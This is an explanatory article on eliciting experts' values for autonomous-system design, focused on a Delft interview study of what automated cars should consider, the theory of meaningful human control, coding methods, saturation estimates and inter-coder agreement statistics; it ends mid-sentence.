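# Expert elicitation of values and considerations for the design of autonomous systems

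## Expert interviews, coding and meaningful human control

Expert elicitation of values is a research method for finding out which human concerns an autonomous system, such as an automated car, a weapon or a robot, should respond to. Researchers interview people who know the technology, sort their answers into categories, and offer the categories to designers and regulators. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their values, considerations or reasons. A value is something a person or group considers important, such as safety or fairness. A consideration is what an expert says the system should do or take into account, such as slowing down near pedestrians. A reason is the human-centred justification for a consideration. For example, a car should slow down near pedestrians because they are easily hurt.

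Suppose an automated car is approaching a crosswalk where a parked van hides part of the pavement, and the car detects nobody. How much should it slow down? Slowing to walking pace would protect any pedestrian hidden by the van, but it would delay the traffic behind even if nobody is there. Traffic law typically requires drivers to give way and take care, without specifying an exact speed. Accident statistics can show how risk rises with speed, but not how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

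Existing safety benchmarks don't help much here either. *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) points to the United Nations guidelines that compare an automated car with a "competent and careful" human driver, for example when another vehicle cuts in. Everyone benefits when the car avoids that collision, so no interests conflict. At the crosswalk, somebody loses a little whatever the car does. A human driver decides on the spot, and not always the same way, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance for every vehicle it sells.

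The argument for consulting experts before designers choose an answer is that experts know which conflicts come up in practice and what a vehicle can perceive, and that a lawyer or a traffic psychologist will notice conflicts that an engineer misses. This knowledge does not make them moral authorities, since a specialist in motion planning, for example, has no special standing to decide how many seconds of delay a pedestrian's safety justifies.

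### The steps of a study

Researchers usually choose experts by purposive sampling, which means picking people for what they know, judging by their publications, positions or experience. Random sampling is rarely possible because nobody keeps a complete register of, say, experts on automated driving. Many researchers add snowball sampling, in which early participants recommend others. Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used both methods to find the 18 experts they interviewed online, who worked in universities and industry in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Snowballing reaches specialists whom a literature search would miss, but people tend to recommend people they know, so the sample can miss a whole school of thought. Counts from such samples also don't generalise, so if 12 of 18 interviewees bring up fairness, researchers can't conclude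 that about two thirds of all experts would.

In a semi-structured interview, every participant gets the same core questions but answers in their own words, and the interviewer may follow up. The wording of the questions matters. Nearly everybody will say yes to "Should the car protect pedestrians?", so the researcher learns nothing from asking it. It is more useful to ask "What should the car consider here, and why?", because participants can then give both a consideration and their reason for it. Follow-up questions can draw out a reason that the expert left unsaid, but an interviewer who offers an example may hear it repeated as an answer. The Delft interviewer offered no prompts and stepped in only when a participant asked for clarification. Researchers usually try the questions on a few colleagues before the interviews.

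The researchers then transcribe the recordings and divide the answers into units, usually statements that each make one point. This takes judgment, because a long answer may contain four considerations and one reason, and the analyst has to decide whether that reason supports all four. Sometimes the speaker gives no reason and the analyst infers one from the context. Methodologists call this reading for latent content, and it is probably where the analyst's own opinions most easily influence the coding.

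One or more coders then assign each unit to a category. The team groups related categories into broader ones and checks the result, usually by having two people code the same units independently, compare their codes and discuss the differences. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Researchers also look for saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new categories. Saturation suggests only that more interviews with similar people, using the same questions, would add little. A snowball sample of like-minded colleagues can reach it quickly.

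### Inductive and directed coding

Coders can get their categories in two ways. Three invented statements from interviews about automated cars show the difference:

1. "Outside a school at three o'clock it should crawl, even if the pavement looks empty. Children run out."
2. "It shouldn't brake so sharply that the car behind hits it."
3. "If it stops for every shadow, people will switch it off and drive themselves."

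In inductive coding, the analyst starts without a list of categories and forms them from the statements. A first pass might produce "children", "traffic behind" and "drivers giving up on the system". After ten more transcripts, the analyst might merge the first two into "protecting other road users" and rename the third "acceptance". Another analyst could just as reasonably put the first two under "speed and braking", because the statements in both are about slowing the car.

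In directed coding, a theory supplies the categories in advance. Suppose it supplies four: normative reasons (moral values, laws, social expectations), strategic reasons (long-term goals and plans), tactical reasons (manoeuvres among other road users) and operational reasons (moment-to-moment control of the vehicle). The school statement is normative because its purpose is to protect vulnerable people. The statement about switching the system off is strategic because it concerns whether people will keep using the system. The braking statement is harder to classify because it could fit three categories: tactical because it mentions the driver behind, operational because it mentions the force on the brake, and normative because avoiding injury is a moral matter. Some studies let coders assign several categories to such a statement, while others require them to choose one.

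The two routes have different names in the standard method texts. Philipp Mayring, who developed much of what researchers now call qualitative content analysis, calls them inductive category development and deductive category application. In their widely used 2005 article, Hsieh and Shannon call them "conventional" and "directed" content analysis. In her 2012 handbook, Margrit Schreier treats a mixture of the two as the normal case. The Delft team also combined them, sorting reasons into the four layers above and then forming finer categories inductively within each layer.

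Directed coding makes studies comparable when teams use the same list of codes. But coders tend to use every code they are given, and Hsieh and Shannon warn that researchers who start from a theory are more likely to find evidence that supports it. So when experts' reasons in a directed study fall into the layers of its framework, this is at best weak support for the framework. The inductive categories within those layers are usually more informative.

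### Values and probabilities

"Expert elicitation" often means something else, namely asking specialists for probabilities. An engineer might put the chance that a certain sensor fails within a year at 0.8. A year later the sensor has failed or it hasn't, and anyone can score the forecast. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

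$$(p - o)^2$$

The engineer scores 0.04 if the sensor failed and 0.64 if it survived, where a lower score is better. A researcher can average each person's scores over many forecasts to see who forecasts well, and then give that person's answers more weight.

When an expert says that a pedestrian's safety matters more than ten seconds of delay, there is no later outcome *o* that could show the statement to be right. Studies of values therefore use other checks, such as whether coders agree, whether new interviews still produce new categories, or whether the same expert gives the same answer a few weeks later. These checks measure stability, so a group of experts could pass all of them and still hold a view that others have good grounds to reject.

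In practice, experts mix the two kinds of answer. "It should slow down, because that prevents injuries" combines a factual claim that traffic data could test with a judgement that preventing injuries justifies the delay. A careful analyst separates them, because evidence can disprove the claim without changing the judgement.

### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

Once researchers have a set of categories, they need to explain what designers should do with them. Much of the work on automated cars draws this explanation from the theory of meaningful human control, which began in the debate on autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without human intervention). *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, is an early demand for such control. It was a reply to a 2011 Ministry of Defence note. According to the note, it would be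 "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and such attacks could be legal.

The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that such a promise rules out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least these elements: the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target, context and likely effects; a human takes a positive action to start the attack; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

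Governments have not agreed on a binding rule on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept a United Nations conference from opening treaty negotiations (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A group of governmental experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

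The meaning of "meaningful human control" has always been unclear, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. Putting a person "in the loop" guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale that no person can follow. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They drew on the philosophy of moral responsibility, specifically John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action can recognise strong reasons and respond to them, and that the process is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help across the street but can't go out recognises the reason to help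 but fails to respond to it. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons that are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both conditions to systems made up of people and machines. The first became tracking, which requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They borrowed the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, along with its two-part test. The system must be such that it would respond to the relevant fact or reason if it were present, and would not behave as though it were present if it were absent. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. A weapon tracks that reason only if it would hold fire when children are there and would not act as though they were there when they are not.

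A system can produce good results and still fail this test. The paper's example is an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but did so by picking up the snow behind the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare a system that tracks properly to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts tracking with classic control theory in engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, even if nobody is touching the controls.

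The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Although they all mean well, the weapon is not under meaningful human control because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

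Cars can produce the same gap. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) describes a driver in Florida who died in 2019 when his Tesla went under a semi-trailer, ten seconds after he switched on the autopilot. David Abbink, a Delft professor of human-robot interaction, argues there that engineers of such systems automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the user, who often has no realistic chance of intervening in time.

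Meaningful human control is necessary for good behaviour but far from sufficient. If a commander uses a weapon because he knows it can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks his reasons and he is clearly to blame for the attack, but the attack is still a crime. The definition also doesn't specify which humans' reasons the system should track. They may be a driver's, a programmer's or a legislator's.

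### A scale from distant to immediate reasons

With so many possible controllers, designers need some way to arrange the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, built one from a model that traffic psychologists already used. John Michon had divided driving in 1985 into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio placed norms and values above these three, because laws and shared expectations also explain why a car does what it does, though no individual driver chose them. The result is a scale that runs from distant reasons to immediate ones:

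- Normative reasons are the most distant. They come from morality, law or social expectation, and their typical holders are a society or its government. Example: people should stop and help after a crash.
- Strategic reasons concern a longer plan, typically the driver's, such as getting home safely.
- Tactical reasons concern a manoeuvre in the current traffic, such as leaving the motorway at this exit.
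- Operational reasons go with the movement itself, such as steering right now.

One turn of the wheel can have a reason at every layer. A driver steers right to take the exit, takes the exit to get home, and follows the rules of the road while doing so. Distance on the scale depends on time and complexity, and only the order counts. A rover on Mars responds to an operator's intention to steer after a delay of about 14 minutes, but that intention is still the most immediate reason for the turn. The scale is continuous, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio divide it into classes for convenience, expecting other users to draw more or fewer. A coder who has to assign a statement to one of four classes is therefore imposing boundaries that the scale does not have.

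The scale changes the diagnosis of some accidents. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car, on autopilot, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's immediate reasons, since it would have slowed had he braked, but not to his more distant reason of arriving alive. A car that detected his inattention and pulled over would have responded better to that reason, so more automation can increase human control.

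Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons. The system should respond to an immediate reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that remain, it should respond to the most immediate. In their example, John is tired and on his way home, and he tries to accelerate past a wreck. His car overrides the pedal, pulls over and tells him to help, because the duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan for the evening. They don't advocate such cars. A different rule could favour the driver's freedom, and they say that which reasons to track is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

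### Why tracking creates a demand for interviews

A system can only track reasons that someone has identified. If nobody on the design team has thought of the fear a pedestrian feels when a car edges forward at a crossing, the specification won't cover edging forward, and the car will respond to that fear only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore say that designers must first establish which people and which moral reasons are relevant in each setting, and how responsive the system should be to them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would write the answer into a "moral operational design domain". Engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can work, and this would add the situations in which it ought to work.

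A common complaint is that the theory offers too little practical guidance. Calvert (2025) makes it in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which follows the concept from defence into driving and robot-assisted surgery. Interviews partly address this by producing a list of candidate reasons, with some record of where each came from. They can't establish which reasons are relevant, as tracking requires, because they only show which ones certain experts believe to be relevant.

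Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a more fundamental philosophical objection in *Reasons for meaningful human control*, arguing that if tracking is to help decide who is responsible, the framework conflicts with moral theories that treat reasons as agent-neutral, as many versions of consequentialism do. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for everyone, so if a child's safety is one, it makes little sense to ask whether it belongs to the driver or the legislator. Elicitation studies in this tradition nevertheless assign a human agent to each reason they code. A consequentialist could still use their lists of reasons but would have less use for the agents assigned to them.

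The practice of asking people about values before building something predates this work. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed value sensitive design at the University of Washington from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place their own theory in that tradition. The approach cycles repeatedly through conceptual work on who has a stake and which values may conflict, empirical studies of those people, and technical work on the design itself. It counts indirect stakeholders as well as users, so a study of a car would include pedestrians. Its methods already include semi-structured interviews that ask whether something is all right and why, and manuals for coding the answers. The main difference is that value sensitive design asks stakeholders directly, while an expert study gets their reasons second-hand from specialists.

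Some criticisms of value sensitive design also apply to expert studies. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued that a predefined list of values can hide those that would emerge from a particular case. Directed coding raises the same worry. Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that defining a value as whatever people consider important lets mere preferences pass for moral values. When an expert reports that passengers dislike sharp braking, for example, someone still has to decide whether that dislike is a reason the car should track.

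## Eighteen experts on what an automated car should consider

The Delft interviews belong to a doctoral project. Suryana (2023), in *Expert Perspectives into Automated Vehicle Motion Planning Aligned with Human Reasons*, modelled the questionnaire on the conditions of the theory of meaningful human control and set three research tasks: identify the relevant people and their reasons in a traffic scenario, find out how those reasons influence the car's path, and measure how far a car takes them into account. Because the project set out to find people with relevant reasons, the answers can give the theory only limited support.

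### The sample

Suryana and colleagues contacted 35 experts, and 18 (51%) agreed to an interview. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry. They reported an average of more than five years of direct involvement in developing automated vehicles. The paper gives the number of countries as seven, which matches the group contacted, but the participants came from only four: seven from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. The team therefore presents the results as Western views.

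The eighteen experts covered a wide range of fields for such a small group, including ethics, motion planning (working out a car's path and speed), human factors, traffic psychology, software quality and safety assurance. But many fields, including law, had only one representative. No regulators, insurers or urban planners took part, and Suryana and colleagues suggest including all three groups in future work.

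### Three open questions

The interviewer shared an online questionnaire on screen and read each question aloud. Participants could open their own copy to reread a question, but only their spoken answers counted. The July 2025 preprint by Suryana and colleagues describes a looser procedure, in which participants went through the questionnaire at their own pace and could skip questions they felt they had already covered.

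The questionnaire runs to Question 21, but the list of categories comes from just three questions:

- Question 2: "What should automated vehicles (AVs) consider when planning a manoeuvre?" Participants had to give one detailed example.
- Question 3 turned to ethics: "Which moral aspects do you believe AVs should consider when planning a manoeuvre?"
- Finally, Question 4 asked how those moral aspects might change the car's plan.

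The experts answered these questions before the interviewer showed them a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist. But the invitation email had already described the study as being about trade-offs in overtaking, so they may well have had overtaking in mind.

Because Question 2 asks for only one example, an expert who described a blind corner without mentioning comfort had not necessarily rejected comfort as a consideration. The questions are also worded in a way that favours some layers over others. They mention planning a manoeuvre, which belongs to the tactical layer, and Question 3 explicitly asks for moral aspects, but nothing prompted experts to discuss long-term plans or moment-to-moment steering and braking. None of the three questions asks for reasons. Most experts gave them anyway, but where they didn't, the analysts had to supply them.

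### From an answer to a category

For each unit of an answer, the analysts recorded what the car should do, why, which people the reason involves, and which layer it belongs to. The paper numbers its participants from 1 to 18, so a reader can follow single answers through these steps. Here is one from expert 5, a Dutch researcher who studies road users and infrastructure:

- Unit: the car should warn the driver sufficiently before the driver takes back control, to prevent confusion and let the driver resume the task safely.
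- Consideration: give a clear and timely warning.
- Reason: prevent confusion, so that the driver can take over safely.
- Human agents: designers and occupants.
- Layer: operational.
- Category, which the team formed afterwards: control transition.

Another analyst could have made several of these decisions differently. Expert 5 wanted a safe takeover, so the answer could have gone under safety. The expert's reason could also count as tactical, because a driver who takes over has to deal with the traffic around the car.

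Expert 17, an American safety consultant, said the car should avoid disrupting traffic because smoother movement saves fuel and reduces emissions, and because unstable traffic makes unsafe encounters more likely. When a reason combined different kinds of justification like this, the coders could assign it to more than one layer.

If an expert gave no reason, the analysts inferred one from the surrounding answer. This is often harmless. Nearly everyone who says the car should brake for a vehicle running a red light would give the same reason, to avoid a collision. But expert 6, who works on the ethics of AI, wanted the car to stop at a red light even when there was no immediate hazard. The reason could be to obey the law, to stay predictable, or to respect society's expectations. The analysts recorded the last of these and put the answer under social appropriateness. The paper doesn't mark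 which reasons the experts stated and which the analysts inferred, so a reader can't tell whether expert 6 gave this one.

One author drew up the initial list of reasons from all the interviews. Coders then sorted them into layers. They agreed much more on normative reasons than on operational ones, and settled their differences through discussion. The team then formed finer categories within the layers.

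### The thirteen categories

The counts below come from the participant numbers that Suryana and colleagues attach to each category.

| Category | Example of what the car should do | Number of experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly so that a pedestrian can judge whether to cross | 9 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15, 18 |
| Safety | Leave extra space where something blocks the view | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 |
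| Rule compliance | Follow traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear | 6 | 1, 3, 11, 12, 16, 18 |
| Fairness | Treat pedestrians and occupants equally, whatever their wealth | 6 | 1, 5, 9, 10, 12, 13 |
| Social appropriateness | Avoid movements that feel threatening to others | 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8, 11 |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | 4 | 5, 7, 9, 13 |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation that disrupts traffic | 3 | 1, 6, 16 |
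| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | 2 | 8, 17 |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic moving smoothly to cut emissions | 1 | 17 |
| Acceptance | Drive so that passengers come to trust the car over time | 1 | 5 |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings, even in routine driving | 1 | 14 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before a takeover | 1 | 5 |
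| Vigilance and readiness | Don't rely on the driver staying alert | 1 | 14 |

(For acceptance, the paper's own table credits expert 5 but its text credits expert 6.)

The counts are not a reliable tally of what the experts valued, because they depend on how each answer was categorized. Eight experts appear under safety, but at least three others who gave safety as part of their reason appear under other categories. Expert 3 wanted the car to infer other people's intentions to avoid unsafe encounters, expert 5 wanted a safe takeover, and expert 9 wanted a fallback that keeps people safe when they make mistakes. Expert 13's wish to avoid harming nearby people and animals appears under fairness, though it would fit at least as well under safety. Moving a few such answers would put safety ahead of interaction management.

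The categories also record topics, and experts who raise the same topic can disagree about it. Under safety, expert 16 wanted the car to protect its occupants first when the situation is uncertain, while expert 10, under fairness, wanted pedestrians and occupants treated equally. Most experts under rule compliance saw traffic law as a moral baseline or at least a stable reference. Expert 17 thought that matching the speed of surrounding traffic can be safer than keeping strictly to the limit, but also wanted the car to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers behave unpredictably. A designer using only the list would learn that rules matter, but not when the car should break them.

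An example of cultural adaptation comes from expert 8, a social scientist, who pointed out that a rule such as "do not harm" would make a Dutch cyclist stop whenever a pedestrian might step out. In practice, Dutch cyclists usually ride on unless the pedestrian clearly commits to crossing. Californians could see riding on as improper or even immoral. The preprint used the same comparison to illustrate "social legitimacy", since renamed social appropriateness, so the boundary between that category and cultural adaptation is not very sharp.

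Some of the thirteen reasons are closer to considerations than to reasons, as the study distinguishes the two. Fairness, comfort and safety can each explain why a car should do something, whereas "control transition", "continuous control" and "interaction management" name things the car does, mostly for safety or predictability. Merging these into the reasons behind them would shorten the list but hide practical detail that a designer can use.

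The categories of control transition and vigilance matter mainly at automation levels 2 and 3, where a human must supervise the car or take over when prompted. They matter less at level 4, where the car needs no human fallback within its operating conditions, and at level 5, where it needs none anywhere. Suryana and colleagues suggest that developers of level 2 and 3 cars could use the findings to prioritise clear takeover warnings. This seems sensible, but only one expert supported it in answering these three questions.

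### Layer, time scale and people

The team uses the framework to distinguish several categories with similar names. They classify each category by the layer of the reason, its time scale (real-time, trip-level or long-term) and the people it refers to. These people fall into seven groups: lawmakers and regulators, the general public, local communities, road users, vulnerable road users, occupants, and designers.

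This helps with categories such as social appropriateness, acceptance and comfort. A car that edges towards a pedestrian may seem threatening, which is a matter of social appropriateness because someone outside the car is judging it at that moment. If a car brakes hard, its passengers are uncomfortable. If it does so on every trip, they may stop trusting automated cars, which is a matter of acceptance and develops over a much longer time.

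*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) includes a diagram of these positions. Rule compliance, fairness, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation and environmental impact appear to fall in the normative layer, and efficiency and acceptance in the strategic one. Safety, interaction management and comfort seem to be tactical. The remaining three, which all concern control of the vehicle, are operational. Most of the experts' examples of safety concerned particular manoeuvres, which may explain why safety is not in the normative layer even though preventing injury is a moral matter.

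The layer of a reason is different from the level of behaviour at which the car acts on it. The two are easy to confuse because the layers and levels have the same four names. The team took the levels from Calvert and Mecacci (2020), *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*. A passenger's wish to arrive on time, for example, is a strategic reason because it concerns the whole trip. The car can act on it at the strategic level by choosing a faster route, or at the tactical level by not hesitating at a junction. Respect for traffic law is a normative reason, but the car acts on it at the tactical level when it drives like a predictable "good driver", and at the operational level when it logs another vehicle's red-light violation.

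Suryana and colleagues cross the thirteen categories with the four levels of behaviour, which gives 52 cells. Experts supplied content for 29, and the other 23 are marked "Not mentioned". Safety is the only category with an entry at every level. The operational level has the fewest entries, five, perhaps because the interviewers didn't ask about it. The team warns that reasons could still exist for the empty cells, which only reflect what came up in the interviews.

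The distinction between layers and levels seems to have been settled late. The preprint contains almost the same table but explains it by "the type and proximity of reasoning involved", which sounds like a description of the layers. According to the published version, the layers were used only to code the reasons, and sorting by level was a separate, exploratory step. Since the table's entries barely changed, the two classifications probably weren't fully independent.

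### Distant people and normative reasons

The main theoretical finding is that reasons at different layers tended to involve different people. Normative reasons typically involved people far from the car, such as policymakers, the general public and local communities. Strategic, tactical and operational reasons more often involved occupants and designers. Suryana and colleagues count this as empirical evidence for the scale of distant and immediate reasons.

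The link between distant people and normative reasons is weak evidence, because the analysts chose a layer for each reason by looking at its time scale and the human agents it involved. The link was also built into the scale, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio assign typical holders to each class of reasons, and the team's coding definitions do much the same. A coder who follows such instructions will associate distant people with normative reasons whatever the experts say.

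In the table of behaviour, all seven normative entries involve lawmakers, the general public or a local community, and none of the other 22 entries does. Eighteen people talking freely would be unlikely to produce such a clean split. One of the seven is expert 17's point about matching the speed of traffic. That entry lists the general public as an agent, but the paper's paraphrase of the point doesn't mention the public. It looks as if the public was listed because the entry had been classed as normative.

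Less predictably, road users, including vulnerable ones, appeared in every layer. The original scale concentrates on drivers, designers and governments rather than pedestrians. If the finding holds, designers need to consider pedestrians in longer-term planning as well as in the software for immediate manoeuvres.

It also isn't clear what makes a reason a particular person's, although the theory concerns whose reasons the car should track. In the study, a "relevant agent" is sometimes the person who benefits, sometimes the one who has to act, and sometimes the one whose expectations matter. The entry for expert 5's takeover warning lists both the occupant, who benefits, and the designer, who has to build it. The reason itself came from a researcher speaking on their behalf.

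### What the framework added and what it fixed

Using the framework, the team had to ask of every answer whom the reason concerns and over what period, which brought out differences between similar categories. Without it, the study would have produced a list of thirteen topics, most of which an engineer could have guessed. Suryana and colleagues also offer the grid as a common reference for other research, to show which reasons and levels each approach covers. The United Nations benchmarks for careful driving, for example, mostly concern legality and competent manoeuvres, while other researchers have modelled cooperation or formalised ethical principles for risk.

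But the interviews aren't evidence that reasons come in four layers, because the team imposed the layers before sorting the answers. The paper mentions no option for reasons that fit none of them. A different number of layers would probably have changed the list, since the team formed its categories within the layers.

The framework also allows only human agents. When expert 13 said the car should avoid harming animals, the team assigned the answer to the general public and road users. An animal's suffering therefore appears in the framework only as something people care about. Someone who thinks it matters in its own right would want to add a column for animals.

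The word "reason" poses a further problem. Suryana and colleagues define reasons as considerations that justify an action, not whatever motivates someone to act. They take this distinction from *Reasons for meaningful human control*, in which Veluwenkamp argues that a system that tracks the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. Yet they define the strategic, tactical and operational layers in terms of "motivations or intentions". Expert 6 wanted the car to consider a passenger's wish to get home sooner. That wish is a motive, but it may not justify a riskier manoeuvre. Some entries on the list may therefore be motives that a car should sometimes ignore.

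The team had more freedom within the layers. None of the coders' starting lists included environmental impact, cultural adaptation or acceptance. Experts also made useful points that went beyond the question. Expert 5 worried that lanes reserved for automated cars would exclude people who can't afford one, and expert 12 objected to safety standards that vary with a user's wealth. The team kept both points, although neither is about planning a manoeuvre.

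### Whether further interviews would have added categories

Suryana and colleagues based their sample size on how many experts were available and checked for saturation afterwards. All thirteen categories had appeared by the 14th of the 18 interviews. The researchers conclude that the major themes had stabilised, and note that comparable interview studies had 9 to 19 participants.

How likely is it that 18 interviews miss something? Suppose a share *p* of all experts would raise a certain concern. A randomly chosen expert fails to raise it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such experts all fail to raise it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it comes up at least once is therefore:

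$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 18 interviews, a concern that 20% of experts would raise has a 98% chance of coming up at least once. The chance is 85% for a concern that 10% would raise and 60% for one that 5% would raise. The team would have needed 59 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing a concern that only 5% would raise. The list therefore probably contains the concerns that are common among experts of this kind, but it could easily be missing a rare one. Rare concerns can matter a lot in safety work, where only one specialist may know about a particular failure.

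These figures are for experts who would raise the concern, a smaller group than those who hold it. If 10% of experts care about noise but only half of them would mention it when asked for one example, the chance of hearing about it falls from 85% to 60%.

The four quiet interviews at the end add less reassurance than they seem to. Five of the thirteen categories have a single expert behind them, and by the paper's table those five come from just three people: experts 5, 14 and 17. If these three had declined, as 17 of the people contacted did not take part, the list would have eight categories. Now imagine the same 18 interviews in random order. The last four bring something new whenever they include one of these three experts. The chance that they include none is:

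$$\frac{15}{18}\times\frac{14}{17}\times\frac{13}{16}\times\frac{12}{15}\approx 0.45$$

So if the same people had given the same answers in a random order, the team would more often than not have missed its sign of saturation, which was four interviews with no new category. If expert 6 raised acceptance, as stated in the text, the chance of seeing that sign falls to about a third. Participants are numbered by sector, academics first, so the numbers don't show when each category first appeared.

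This arithmetic assumes a random sample, but Suryana and colleagues recruited experts through their own professional networks and then through recommendations. Concerns common in those circles were therefore more likely to appear than the formula implies, and concerns from outside them were less likely. The team doesn't claim that the list is exhaustive and expects other cultures and professions to add to it. Interviewing another 40 vehicle researchers, for example, would probably not have added a concern that occurs mainly to insurers.

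## How far the coders of those interviews agreed

Suryana and colleagues checked one step of their analysis, the sorting of reasons into the four layers, to see whether a second analyst would do it the same way given the same answers. Saturation doesn't show this, because it only indicates whether new experts would bring new categories.

Coders, all of them authors of the paper, went separately through the list of reasons that one author had drawn up, and assigned each reason to a layer. For each layer the team treated the choice as a yes-or-no decision (does this reason belong here?) and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

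- Normative (the team calls this layer "moral" here): 0.77 between coders 1 and 2
- Tactical: 0.62 between coders 1 and 3
- Strategic: 0.11 to 0.22
- Operational: 0.00 to 0.18

A common scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch labels kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and those up to 0.20 "slight". The cut-offs are conventions, but the gap between the kappas here is too wide for that to matter. Coders mostly agreed on which reasons were normative, but their agreement on operational reasons was little or no better than chance.

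The figures are also incomplete. The paper reports that two authors did the coding but also refers to three coders. Perhaps the author who wrote the list also sorted it and was the third coder. Three coders make three pairs, so four layers should give twelve kappas, but the paper reports only two single values and two ranges. It gives 0.77 and 0.62 as examples and describes tactical agreement as "moderate to substantial", which on the Landis and Koch scale suggests that another pair scored 0.60 or lower. The account of reliability omits the number of reasons on the list and any margin of error.

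### How kappa corrects for chance

Two coders who never read the statements would still agree on some of them. If each says "no" to a random 95% of statements, they agree on about 90%. Kappa therefore compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For a yes-or-no decision, where coder A says yes to a share *a* of the statements and coder B to a share *b*, chance agreement is:

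$$p_e=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

Here is an invented example with 100 statements and a rare category:

| | B: operational | B: not operational |
|---|---|---|
| **A: operational** | 1 | 4 |
| **A: not operational** | 5 | 90 |

The coders agree on 91 statements out of 100. But coder A says yes to 5% of them and coder B to 6%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.896. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.13. Many researchers find such a low kappa odd, because the coders agree on nearly everything.

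The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 partly to avoid this result. Halpin, in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, discusses it alongside kappa, simple percent agreement and several other options. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on statements they find hard, and treats a very uneven split between yes and no as a sign that there are few of these. With *q* as the average share of yes answers, chance agreement becomes:

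$$p_e=2q(1-q)$$

In the example, *q* is 0.055, so chance agreement is only 0.104 and AC1 is (0.91 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104), or about 0.90. Agreement on the same 100 decisions looks excellent by AC1 but nearly worthless by the other measure.

AC1 shouldn't be taken as the true figure, because it also counts agreement on which statements aren't operational, and that doesn't help an engineer who wants a list of the operational reasons. Between them, the coders called ten of the 100 statements operational, but they agreed on only one of those ten. If they hadn't agreed on even that one, with A choosing five statements, B choosing six others, and both saying no to the remaining 89, AC1 would still be about 0.88.

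Kappa can also be low when a category isn't rare. If, out of 100 statements, both coders apply the category to 28, coder A alone to 22, coder B alone to 21 and neither to 29, they agree on only 57%, and kappa and AC1 are both about 0.14. Readers can tell this case from that of a rare category only if researchers publish the four counts behind each kappa.

### Rare category or real disagreement

Suryana and colleagues don't report those counts, and their published results show only indirectly how rare each kind of reason was. They have deposited a dataset with their lists of reasons and agreement metrics. Anyone with the coders' separate decisions could fill in the small table above for each pair and layer.

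The dissertation by Suryana includes the full table of what experts wanted the car to do, with 44 separate entries. Nine are at the normative level, 12 at the strategic, 17 at the tactical and six at the operational. These are levels of behaviour rather than layers of reasons, and the team settled them after discussion, so they are only a rough guide. Still, suppose that coders sorting 44 reasons had each used the four layers in those proportions. The reported kappas would then imply roughly the following overlaps:

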